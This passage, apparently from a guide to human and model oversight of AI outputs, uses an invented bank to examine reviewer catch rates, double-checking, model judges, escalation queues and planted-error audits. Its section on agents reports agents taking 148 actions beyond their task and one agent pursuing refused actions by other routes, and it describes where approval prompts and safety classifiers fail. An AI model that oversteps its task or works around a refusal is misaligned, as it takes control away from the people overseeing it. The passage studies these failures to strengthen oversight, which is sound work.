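Another well-known figure seems to show the opposite. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI tools that write clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes "from 63.6% to 7.8%". The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which followed 217 dictated notes from two American health care organizations. The software transcribed speech and was not the kind of language model that drafts letters.

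A professional transcriptionist edited the software's text for each note, and the physician who had dictated the note then reviewed and signed it.

| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The total fell by 427, or 91%, at the transcriptionist stage. It fell by only 20 more, about half of what remained, by the time physicians signed. The drop to 7.8% is therefore mostly evidence for the transcriptionists' work rather than for a professional's final sign-off.

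Some physicians seem to have hardly read their notes before signing them. Transcriptionists leave a mark where they can't make out a word, and the physician is supposed to fill in the missing word. Zhou and colleagues found 16 signed notes that still contained such marks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant.

Transcriptionists probably did so much better than the physicians in Biro's simulation for several reasons. They have the recording, so they can usually find the right answer in a few seconds. Editing is their whole job, whereas it interrupts a physician's other work. The software's text averaged about 38 errors of all kinds per note, so nobody would assume that a note was clean. Many of the errors also looked odd, such as "cereal" for "serial". By contrast, a false statement in a fluent reply to a patient looks like any other sentence, and the physician has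 to open the patient's record to discover the error.

Clinicians may be more selective at work than in a simulation. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In three trials on real messages, clinicians initially used 12% to 20% of the drafts, and in one of these trials they sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. However, the drafts came from GPT-4, and clinicians complained about their tone and relevance as well as their accuracy. Better writing could lead clinicians to use more drafts without improving their ability to find errors.

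In another study in the same review, oncologists judged that about 7% of GPT-4's draft messages for hypothetical cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death.

Showing the matching record beside each statement, as in a citation check, would make the bank's review more like transcription. The reviewer would still have to read the file to find omissions.

### What might raise the catch rate

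Institutions can reduce overreliance by having reviewers commit to an answer before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI code auditors, cites earlier research with people that supports this. A complaint reviewer could read the file, write down the amount, the outcome and the reason, and only then open the model's draft.

A recent trial complicates the advice to answer before seeing the model's analysis. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 American physicians working with a customized version of GPT-4. Those who saw its analysis before giving their own scored 85%, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82%. The difference was not statistically significant, and both groups scored higher than physicians using conventional resources, who scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps,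 physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

But the AI scored 87% by itself, and nobody had planted errors in its advice, so the trial measured how well physicians use good advice more than how well they reject bad advice. A reviewer's job is to catch the bad advice, so the earlier research is probably the better guide to how well reviewers do.

Committing first also takes time. If it adds two minutes to each complaint review, it costs $1.33 more per letter. If 2% of drafts contain a $500 error, committing first saves money only when it raises the catch rate by more than 13 percentage points, for example from 60% to 74%.

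Asking reviewers a well-chosen question may take less effort. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several prompts on 214 people reviewing an AI's plan for a piece of writing. A prompt to examine the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Participants thought a "what if" prompt was more helpful, so a bank shouldn't choose between prompts by asking staff which they prefer. For a refusal letter, the bank could ask reviewers which of the letter's assumptions aren't established in the file.

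Explanations from the model have mixed effects. In the study of 457 clinicians, image-based explanations didn't significantly protect them from wrong advice. But *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which radiologists saw GPT-4's output, with its errors left in, as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step argument. Those who saw the step-by-step argument were the most accurate.

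*Trusting the Tool* offers a likely reason for the difference. According to research it cites, explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking the output easier than doing the task alone. For example, a reviewer can check "refused because the customer's registered phone approved the payment on 3 March" against the file, but "refused after a careful review of the evidence" contains no specific claim to check.

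Expertise helps reviewers catch errors, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were simulated and did not come from a language model. The first ten were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

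| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers did more than twice as well as inexperienced ones, but they still got most of those mammograms wrong. The readers had seen ten good suggestions first, which is also worrying because a bank's tool builds trust in much the same way. By the time a complaint tool has produced 300 clean drafts, its reviewers are used to approving them.

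Time alone isn't enough for reviewers to catch errors either. Physicians in the Pakistani trial had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, twice what the bank allows for a letter, and still followed bad advice. Too little time would presumably make reviews worse, which limits how many letters one person can review.

Reviewers also need to be able to reject a draft without being penalized. *From model failure to system harm* cites recent work arguing that a clinician's presence isn't enough without the knowledge and mental space to judge, the authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. Chaturvedi and colleagues add that oversight depends on whether the institution will accept the consequences of an override. A bank's reviewer who has the authority to reject letters still has a reason not to if approving one takes a single click, while rejecting it takes ten minutes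 of paperwork that counts against their daily target.

### Adding a second reviewer

If two reviewers each miss 40% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. But if the second reviewer just accepts the first one's decision half the time, every error the first reviewer missed gets through in that half, so the pair misses 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or 28%.

Two people can also miss the same errors without speaking to each other. Suppose half the errors are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, and half are hard and each reviewer misses 70% of them. Each reviewer misses 40% of all errors, but both miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% overall.

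| Illustrative arrangement | Errors missed | Harmful errors left, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40% | 8 |
| Two, with independent misses | 16% | 3.2 |
| Two, who find the same errors hard | 25% | 5 |
| Two, with the second ratifying half the time | 28% | 5.6 |
| Two, with the second always ratifying | 40% | 8 |

Under the bank's cost rule, a second review of every complaint letter wouldn't be worth the cost even if it were fully independent, because it would save $2.40 a letter and cost $4. The same $4 review of a $400,000 payment would be worth the cost if the chance of error were above about one in 24,000.

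Many hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of this practice in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019). None of the studies involved language models, only three were of good quality, and none measured harm to patients. The reviewers found little compelling evidence that double-checking significantly reduces errors.

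Some studies support double-checking. In a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, 33% of those who had to double-check caught a planted dose error, compared with 9% of those who checked alone. All the double-checkers noticed a wrong drug, compared with 54% of the others. But the two groups handled different drugs, and nurses may be more careful with insulin, which the double-checkers handled. In an observational study at a Finnish hospital, the odds of an error were less than half as high when nurses double-checked.

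The reviewed studies rarely described how the second check worked. Only three reported whether and how they distinguished an independent check from a primed one, in which one nurse tells the other what to expect. In a British children's hospital, nurses followed the double-checking procedure at least 90% of the time for 11 of 15 steps. They followed it only 30% of the time when calculating the dose, a step where a second person working alone could easily expose a mistake. Junior nurses may also hesitate to correct a senior colleague, as researchers saw in the simulation.

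Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) later measured independence directly in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*. According to PCHSS's *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…*, they observed 298 nurses caring for more than 1,500 young patients. The nurses almost always carried out the checks the hospital required, but rarely did so independently. Primed checks, which are not independent, reduced neither the number nor the severity of errors compared with a single check. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

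The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organization, accepts that good studies of independent double checks are lacking, but argues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should still use them judiciously. That is reasonable, because weak evidence of a benefit isn't evidence of no benefit, and Westbrook and colleagues saw too few independent checks to conclude that they don't work. But a hospital can't assume its checks are independent just because its records are complete. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* makes the same point and lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles.

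For the payment agent, the bank could hide the first approver's decision until the second has recorded their own. It could also give them different tasks, because two people who independently read the same forged message may well both believe it. One could compare the payment with the invoice, while the other phones the supplier on a number already on file to confirm the account details.

### Models that review models

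A language model can review every letter without fatigue and costs much less than six minutes of an employee's time, but it may make the same errors as the drafting model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judge models marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answer. As a result, they overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider.

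More judges help less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judge models. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that a correlated panel is worth:

effective judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation between their errors. For ten judges, that is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, the figure Hossain and colleagues report. If the correlation stayed at 0.21, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. A bank that sees ten models approve a letter should be much less impressed than if ten unconnected experts had done so.

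In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), self-review, in which a model checks its own answers, caught a larger share of errors than any other arrangement, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers. Self-review needed 6.6 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from another model family, and only the outside reviewer significantly improved accuracy. Self-review did little damage mainly because the answering model kept its original answer after 15 of 18 false rejections. In the other three cases, it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

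If a model reviewer rejected 35% of the bank's 980 sound drafts, employees would have to reread 343 harmless letters and would soon start ignoring the reviewer's warnings.

Other experiments have also found models too strict. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analyzed 4,551 judgments by model overseers on compliance tasks, where the evidence against a wrong answer was always visible. Adding an elaborate record of how the work had been done made some overseers confidently reject correct work, though it didn't make them miss errors. A bank would not detect this problem if it tested a model reviewer only on faulty letters.

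Models can also rate their own work too highly. The research group Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that models ranked their own output above better human work. So if an employee corrects a model's draft, that model is a poor choice to decide which version the bank should send.

Catch rates also depend on the kind of error. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer caught 89% of cases in which a brief contained another company's figure, but only 44% to 67% of the other planted errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that model judges were much worse at noticing what an AI-written clinical note left out than what it got wrong. The researchers changed what the judge checked, how it answered, how many votes it had and how they worded the prompt, and also let software rewrite the prompt, but none of these changes made the judges reliable enough to pick out individual notes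 with omissions.

What a reviewer sees matters as much for a model as for a person. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI was supposed to analyze each case independently, but it tended to repeat physicians' answers when they submitted them first. In a sample of cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. *Counting the Bandages* cites a study in which model judges still leaned toward an earlier score after being warned to disregard it. It also cites a study in which removing misleading information from code restored a model's ability to find faults, while a warning did not.

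The bank should therefore give a model reviewer the complaint, the file and the draft, but not the drafting model's confidence or an employee's verdict. The reviewer should come from another provider, and the bank should test it on both sound and faulty letters. Ordinary software can check that each letter includes the notice of rights. If the model reviewer objects to a passage, an employee can look at it more closely. If it approves the letter, an employee should still review it without being told of the approval.

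## Escalation and the limits of reviewers' time

A reviewer who can't judge a complaint letter needs somewhere to send it. If the policy is to "escalate complex cases to a senior colleague", each employee has to decide which cases are complex, whom to ask and how long to wait, and employees with a full queue will tend to decide that a case is simple.

A workable rule includes a trigger, a recipient, a deadline, an interim arrangement and a power to stop the process. For disputed transfers, the invented bank could write: "If the customer says a relative or carer may have made the transfer, the fraud specialist on duty decides the case within two working days. Until then, nobody sends the letter and the customer keeps her provisional credit. The specialist can reverse the refusal or switch off the drafting tool for all such cases."

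Escalation should depend on details that two employees reading the same file should agree on, such as whether the customer mentioned a relative, rather than on whether the case is complex, which they could easily disagree about. The recipient should be a specific role with a deputy, because nobody feels responsible for a shared inbox. If the specialist misses the deadline, the case should go to the specialist's manager. If the software sent the letter instead, letters would be approved automatically whenever the specialist was too busy to review them. The interim arrangement determines who bears the burden of a delay, which here is the bank. The specialist needs the power to stop the process because one escalated letter may reveal a fault in hundreds of others.

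### Choosing a trigger

| Trigger | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | The customer mentions a relative, a death or a threat | Staff can spot it before anyone drafts a letter | Misses errors in ordinary cases |
| Money at stake | A payment above $10,000 | Easy to automate | Ignores how likely an error is |
| Model uncertainty | A confidence score below a set level | Picks out individual outputs | Misses confident errors |
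| Disagreement between checkers | One model approves a letter and another rejects it | Can expose an error that one checker missed | Misses errors that both checkers make |
| Customer objection | The customer says the phone call never happened | Brings in facts that aren't in the file | Comes after the letter, and only from people who object |

Review triggers based on dollar amounts are also easy to evade. A fraudster who learns that a manager checks payments above $10,000 can ask for $9,900, so the bank should also apply the limit to the total of recent payments to the same account.

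Many models are poorly calibrated, so a confidence score can add cases to the queue but shouldn't remove a case that another trigger put there. When checkers disagree, the person who settles the disagreement should start from the file, as any independent reviewer should.

A customer's objection is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, found that the payments company Block had treated Cash App customers unfairly by failing to provide effective customer service (*Consent Order*, 2025). At the invented bank, an objection to a refusal should go to someone who took no part in that decision.

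The bank could apply the topic, money and objection triggers without exception, then use scores and disagreements to decide how to spend the remaining reviewer time.

### When there are too few reviewers

Suppose the bank extends its drafting tool to all customer complaints and now sends 2,000 replies a day. If each review takes six minutes, reviewing every reply would take 200 hours a day, so the bank flags 20% of them for review. Those 400 reviews still take 40 hours. If one person can review attentively for five hours a day, the bank needs eight reviewers working each day, plus cover for absences.

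*Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which describes a system that screens work before a language model reviews it, sets out what determines the size of such a queue. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *q* the share of wrong outputs that the screen flags and *f* the share of sound outputs that it flags by mistake, then

share flagged = *p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × *f*,

and a share *p* × (1 − *q*) is wrong but never reaches a reviewer. If 2% of the bank's replies contain a harmful error and the screen flags 80% of those, the day's queue holds 32 harmful letters and 368 sound ones. Another eight harmful letters go out unreviewed. Reviewers who catch 60% of the errors they see stop about 19, so 21 harmful letters still go out on a fully staffed day.

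Now suppose two of the eight reviewers leave, and 30 hours of review time a day remain. For the table, we assume that shorter reviews catch 45% of errors and that the 300 highest-scoring letters include 28 of the harmful ones.

| Illustrative response | Reviews a day | Minutes each | Harmful letters sent, per 2,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full staff | 400 | 6 | 21 |
| Hold letters until someone is free | 300 | 6 | 21, some of them late |
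| Shorten each review | 400 | 4.5 | 26 |
| Flag 15% instead of 20% | 300 | 6 | 23 |

If the bank holds letters, its backlog grows by 100 a day. After 20 working days, 2,000 letters are waiting, nearly seven days' work for six reviewers. According to a New York State order quoted by BankersOnline, Block's backlog of alerts about suspicious transactions grew from 18,000 in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020, partly because the company failed to predict how many staff it would need as its customer base grew. Those alerts did not come from a language model.

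Even 40 hours of staff time isn't enough for 40 hours of work, because letters arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard queueing formula:

average wait = *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²) / 2 × average handling time,

where *ρ* is the share of the team's capacity in use and *c* measures how much handling times vary. By this formula, cutting the team's capacity from 50 hours a day to 42 makes the average wait about six times as long, although 42 hours still covers the work. Missed errors make matters worse when they return as appeals to the same staff.

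Shortening reviews keeps the queue short, which hides the problem, and some evidence suggests that it also lowers quality. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites research on patent examiners who had less time for each application after they were promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Reviewers may also raise the threshold without anyone telling them to. In the model by Bartolucci and Vivo, checking a draft is worthwhile only if its chance of error exceeds *θ* / (*κK*), where *θ* is the harm from the delay that reviewing causes, *κ* is how effectively review removes errors and *K* is the loss from a missed error. As the queue grows, *θ* rises and reviewers let riskier drafts through. In one simulation, the threshold rose from a 10.6% chance of error to 32.9% when risky drafts became more common. This result is theoretical, but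 it shows that careful, rational people could check less just when more of the drafts are dangerous.

In a real case, though again without a language model, U.S. Bank, a large American bank, set a threshold to fit its staff. It capped the number of alerts from the software it used to look for signs of money laundering. From 2007, staff also investigated samples of transactions just below the cut-off. In November 2011 they concluded that, over the past year, an average of 50% of the sampled transactions had led to a report of suspicious activity. According to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from FinCEN, the US agency that enforces the rules against money laundering, the bank kept the caps because they let it employ fewer investigators. The bank had about 30 investigators, and it stopped the sampling in April 2012.

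A later review of part of the period led the bank to file more than 2,000 late reports on transactions worth over $700 million. FinCEN also fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

Raising a threshold can be a reasonable response to a staff shortage. In the illustrative table, it does less damage than rushing every review, as long as the scores are good at finding errors. At U.S. Bank, however, staff had evidence that the threshold was in the wrong place, and managers ignored it. The invented bank could require a named executive outside the complaints department to approve any change to the threshold after seeing the results of such sampling. It could also decide in advance to stop adding new uses to the reviewers' queue if flagged letters wait more than two days.

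If the workload keeps growing, hiring more reviewers only delays the overload. Naito calculates that with 30% growth a year, doubling a fixed review capacity delays it by 2.6 years.

### Predicting which answers are wrong

A bank can make better use of its reviewers' hours by flagging fewer letters that have nothing wrong with them. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, tested a way to do this in content moderation, where a language model checks whether a post or video breaks a rule. The model could answer yes, no, "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". A second, much simpler statistical model then estimated the chance that the answer was right, based on the probabilities the language model gave to its possible answers, its stated confidence and whether it had labelled the case inconclusive. A person would review any answer for which this estimate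 fell below a threshold.

The kind of inconclusive answer also helps determine who should handle a case. Bachar and colleagues would send cases that lack evidence to senior reviewers, and report gaps in the policy to its authors so they can revise it. At the bank, a case with a missing call log would go to a senior investigator. If the policy doesn't say who bears the loss when a carer makes a transfer, senior investigators could disagree, so the policy's authors should settle the question. The experiments used posts and videos with known answers and tested only the sorting, so they don't show whether this routing leads to better decisions.

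Among the models tested, all of which are now old, the largest saving came with GPT-4o mini on text posts. The reported cost fell 71%, from $132 with the best simple measure of uncertainty to $38, and the number of reviews fell from 331 to 148. The savings were smaller with every other model, and three of the nine models produced no saving on videos.

The researchers set the cost of a review at about 0.64 of the cost of a missed error. If *s* is the chance that an answer is right, and reviewers correct every wrong answer they see, trusting the answer is cheaper when

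(1 − *s*) × 1 < 0.64, or *s* > 0.36.

Trusting an answer that is probably wrong can be reasonable here because an error costs only about one and a half times as much as a review. For complaint letters, where an error costs far more than a review, the threshold for trusting an answer would be about 0.99.

However, Bachar and colleagues report that the best threshold was consistently near 0.5. Their cost formula may explain part of this. It adds the cost of an error when the system misses it and subtracts the same cost when the system catches it, which doubles the value of catching an error and raises the break-even point to 0.68. The remaining gap may exist because the scores aren't true probabilities. The researchers removed many correct answers from the training data and tried different weights for right and wrong answers, and both can shift the scores. They also chose the threshold on a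 small set of cases, which makes the result noisy. The published results don't show how much each of these matters.

Because of the double counting, a company would spend more than $38. Trusting every answer would have let through 150 errors at a cost of $127, or about 85 cents each. A review therefore costs about 54 cents, and the 148 reviews come to $80. The published figures imply that the system still missed roughly 50 errors, which brings the total to about $120. The second model is thus much cheaper than the best simple measure, which would have cost more than $200 on the same basis, but only slightly cheaper than trusting every answer.

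An institution that uses such a tool should work out the cost of a few cases by hand before it accepts a vendor's savings figure.

### Which errors to review first

Even a perfect list of wrong answers may be too long for the available reviewers to check. *Risk Is Not Review Value* compares ranking answers by risk alone with ranking them by the value of a review, which also depends on harm, ease of repair and cost.

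The benchmark has 720 answers to questions about financial documents and scientific claims, and half of them are wrong. Reviewers can check 144 answers, or 20%. Even if all 144 were wrong, 216 of the 360 wrong answers, or 60%, would go unreviewed. Ranking by risk left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed and ranking by value left 60.0%, so both methods did about as well as possible on this measure.

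The results differed much more after repair. The share of wrong answers still exposed was 0.881 when the system ranked by risk and 0.716 when it ranked by value. Both methods filled the queue with wrong answers, but only about 43 of those selected by risk were repairable under the benchmark's definition, compared with about 102 of those selected by value. A reviewer can correct a wrong figure, for example, by copying the right one from the cited table. An answer that stretches a finding beyond the group it covers is harder to fix, because the evidence may not supply one correct wording.

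This result depends heavily on how the researchers built the test. They planted the errors and used fixed rules, not human reviewers, to determine which ones counted as repaired. The method also left all the stretched findings unreviewed. When the researchers weighted errors by severity, ranking by value left more harm exposed than ranking by risk (0.668 compared with 0.549). Raising the assumed ease of fixing errors by 0.2 erased the advantage after repair.

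The repair measure also does not count the benefit of stopping an answer that nobody can fix. For example, a bank reviewer can hold a misleading letter without knowing how to rewrite it. Sorting by ease of repair is a sensible way to prioritize an ordinary reviewer's work, but severe errors that are hard to fix should go to a specialist instead of to the bottom of the list.

### Agents that ask permission all day

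An agent that asks for approval before every step also takes a few seconds of reviewers' attention each time. People who answer hundreds of these prompts may develop approval fatigue, meaning they stop looking closely at what they approve.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But when the agent presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time.

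Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, which checks each action and blocks those it flags as dangerous, stopped 89% of the same commands.

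The classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people blocked six that the classifier allowed. Both allowed about 110 other dangerous commands, so checking for disagreements between them would not have caught those.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it published the figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. The article doesn't report how often the classifier blocks safe commands. Still, the drop from 17% to 5% is a strong reason not to rely on the fiftieth approval of the day.

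People who review finished code may also become less strict. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' code may have improved, though, which the researchers couldn't measure. The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, perhaps because reviewers had more work waiting.

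With experience, some users of AI agents apparently move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, citing an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The rate at which users interrupted it also rose, from 5% to 9%.

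Letting users write their own rules about when an agent must ask doesn't solve the problem. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a simulated working day in which agents under such rules took 148 actions that went beyond their task. Users had approved 133 of them when the agent asked.

Approval prompts are also hard to judge when they show a command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo an action, and that irreversible actions should require stronger confirmation.

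Suppose the bank's payment agent takes ten steps for each of its 80 monthly payments. If it asked for approval at every step, reviewers would get 800 requests a month, most of them about opening invoices and looking up suppliers. The bank could let the agent read those records freely and require approval only before it sends money or changes a supplier's account details. Each request should show the amount, the recipient and whether the account number is new.

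*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask users to approve a plan instead of each step. The high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that people read them. But someone approving a plan to "pay this month's invoices" can't tell from the plan that one invoice is forged, so the bank would still need to approve the payments.

A refusal also has to stop the agent from pursuing the same action by another route. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued by other means. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. That trigger is observable, but it returns the decision to someone who may already have stopped reading the prompts. The bank could use the same trigger to pause its payment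 agent and call the fraud specialist.

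## Checking that the rules still work

A bank's reviewers could go from reading every refusal letter in January to approving most of them unread by June, even though the written rules haven't changed. To notice this, someone needs records made at the time that show what happened to individual letters.

### What to record

Here is what the invented bank might keep for one complaint letter. (All the bank's figures are again illustrative.)

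| Field | Entry | What it helps to find out later |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Dated version of 14 September, default settings | Whether errors began with an update |
| Prompt | Refusal template 7, with the full text | Whether the instructions caused the error |
| Sources | Model received the account record and investigation file; reviewer opened only the account record | Whether the reviewer could have seen the error |
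| Tier | 3 | Whether the letter went through the right gates |
| Reviewer | Employee 114, who did not decide the claim | Whether the review was independent |
| Time spent | 1 minute 50 seconds | Whether the reviewer rushed |
| Change made | Corrected a date, then approved | Which errors the model tends to make |
| Outcome | Customer appealed; bank refunded $180 | Whether the review missed something |

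Software can fill in most of the record automatically. The reviewer should choose the type of change from a short list, because a field that only records "edited" doesn't distinguish moving a comma from removing an invented phone call. The outcome may not be known for weeks, so the record needs a case number that links it to any appeal. Letters sent without review also need a record, including the rule that allowed this.

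### What the usual measures hide

Banks already monitor their numerical models after launch. A similar dashboard for the gates would be hard to interpret, because a result on most of the obvious measures could have either a harmless explanation or a worrying one.

| Measure | Reassuring reading | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Few rejections | The drafts are good | Reviewers approve without reading |
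| An average of six minutes per review | Reviewers read carefully | Half the reviews take 20 seconds, and the rest include a coffee break |
| Two reviewers nearly always agree | Both are right | One copies the other, or both miss the same errors |
| Few escalations | The cases are simple | Staff don't want to wait for the specialist |
| Few appeals | The letters are fair | Customers don't know they can appeal |

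Setting a target for any of these measures makes it less informative. If the bank expected reviewers to reject 2% of letters, they could reach that rate by rejecting letters for trivial punctuation errors.

### Planting errors

The bank can find out why rejections are rare by slipping letters with known errors into the queue. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 letters a week and each correctly rejects 12, so the dashboard shows the same rejection rate for both. The bank gives each team 50 planted letters. The first team catches 45 and the second catches 10. If the teams catch real errors at the same rates, the first team's letters contained about 13 harmful errors, of which one or two went out. The second team's letters contained about 60, of which 48 went out.

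A test of 50 planted letters gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If staff catch 30 of the 50, the rate is 60%, with a 95% range of about 45% to 74%. Twelve rejections of real letters would then mean that about eight harmful letters went out, but the number could be from four to 15. Narrowing the range to five percentage points either side would take about 370 planted letters.

The rough figure may still be good enough to act on. If 2% of drafts contain an error that costs $500, and a review costs $4, review saves money if it catches more than 40% of those errors. Even the bottom of the range is above 40%.

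The planted errors need to resemble the real ones. Suppose 25 of the 50 planted errors are false statements, of which staff catch 23, and 25 are omissions, of which they catch seven. The total is still 30 out of 50. But if four in five of the bank's real errors are omissions, staff would catch only about 41% of the errors in real letters, and review would be barely worthwhile.

Planting five letters a week for ten weeks would be a fairer test than planting 50 in one week. Adding 50 to the 20 letters that have real errors that week would make faults three and a half times as common as usual, and reviewers who keep finding faults will probably look harder. Staff should know that the bank plants errors, but not when or where.

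The bank shouldn't use such small numbers to judge individuals, because a reviewer who normally catches 60% of errors has about a one-in-six chance of catching four or fewer out of ten.

Airport security offers a precedent from outside language models. Screeners could go years without seeing a real bomb or gun in a bag, so many airports use software that projects stored X-ray images of weapons onto images of passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the aim is to improve detection and that many countries require the practice. Airports also use the software to identify screeners who miss too much.

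The precedent shows that an industry can plant errors routinely, but it is weaker evidence that doing so helps people catch more errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues had screeners rate how realistic the images looked, and they warn that visible flaws and implausible scenes could make the method less effective. A planted letter has the same problem if, for example, it is the only one that misspells the customer's name.

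A reviewer who misses a planted error approves a real letter containing a false statement, whereas a screener who misses a projected gun only lets through an ordinary suitcase. The bank's software therefore has to hold every letter with a planted error after approval so that it isn't sent.

### Letters that nobody reviewed

Planted errors measure only what happens to letters that reach a reviewer. Suppose the bank reviews 200 of its 1,000 weekly letters, and four of the other 800 contain a harmful error. The bank may never hear of those four unless a customer complains.

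The bank monitors direct use with a weekly random sample of 50 letters, which can find such errors, but only slowly. In any one week, there is a 77% chance that the sample includes none of the four, so finding no errors is weak evidence that there were none. Over 20 weeks, the marker would read 1,000 letters and expect to find about five harmful errors. Five in 1,000 gives a 95% range of roughly 0.2% to 1.2%, or between one and nine harmful letters a week.

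The sample has to come from all 800 letters. U.S. Bank's investigators sampled transactions just below their cut-off, which is a good way to learn whether a cut-off is too high. But that method would miss errors in letters that the scoring system rates among the safest.

The bank can add a few reviewer-approved letters to the same sample. These letters contain real errors, so they help check whether the planted errors were too easy to spot.

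### When to reopen a tier

If a tier is reviewed only once a year, a change made the week after a review goes unchecked until the next one, so the bank also needs a list of events that trigger an earlier review. When one of these events occurs, someone outside the project goes through the grading questions again and decides which tests to repeat.

A vendor update usually doesn't change the grade, because a wrongful refusal harms the customer as much as before. But the test results came from the old version and may not apply to the new one. Each time the bank's software requests a draft, it can compare the model's version with the one in the inventory and send every letter to a reviewer if they differ. This check misses updates that the vendor makes without changing the version number, so the bank still has to rerun old test cases periodically.

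A new data source can introduce errors that nobody tested for. If the complaint tool starts to receive automatic transcripts of phone calls, a letter may misquote a customer because the software transcribed the call incorrectly. Checking the letter against the transcript would not reveal the error.

A new group of users can change the risk of using a tool even if the tool stays the same. The bank put its meeting summaries in Tier 1 because attendees would correct a mistake the next day. If managers begin reading the summaries instead of attending, the summaries' weight in decisions might rise from 1 to 3, and the bank's mixed rule would move them to Tier 2.

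A new power to act is the easiest change to recognize and probably the most dangerous to overlook. Giving the complaint tool a "send" function may take one programmer an afternoon, but it removes a person's chance to stop a letter before it goes out. The bank can require a new grade before anyone gives the tool a new permission.

Finally, a near miss should prompt the bank to review the tier. The bank needs a narrow definition of a near miss that excludes the errors reviewers catch every day. It could count any error that passed every check and did no harm only because of luck or an outsider, such as a payment to a fraudster that the receiving bank rejected.

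### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

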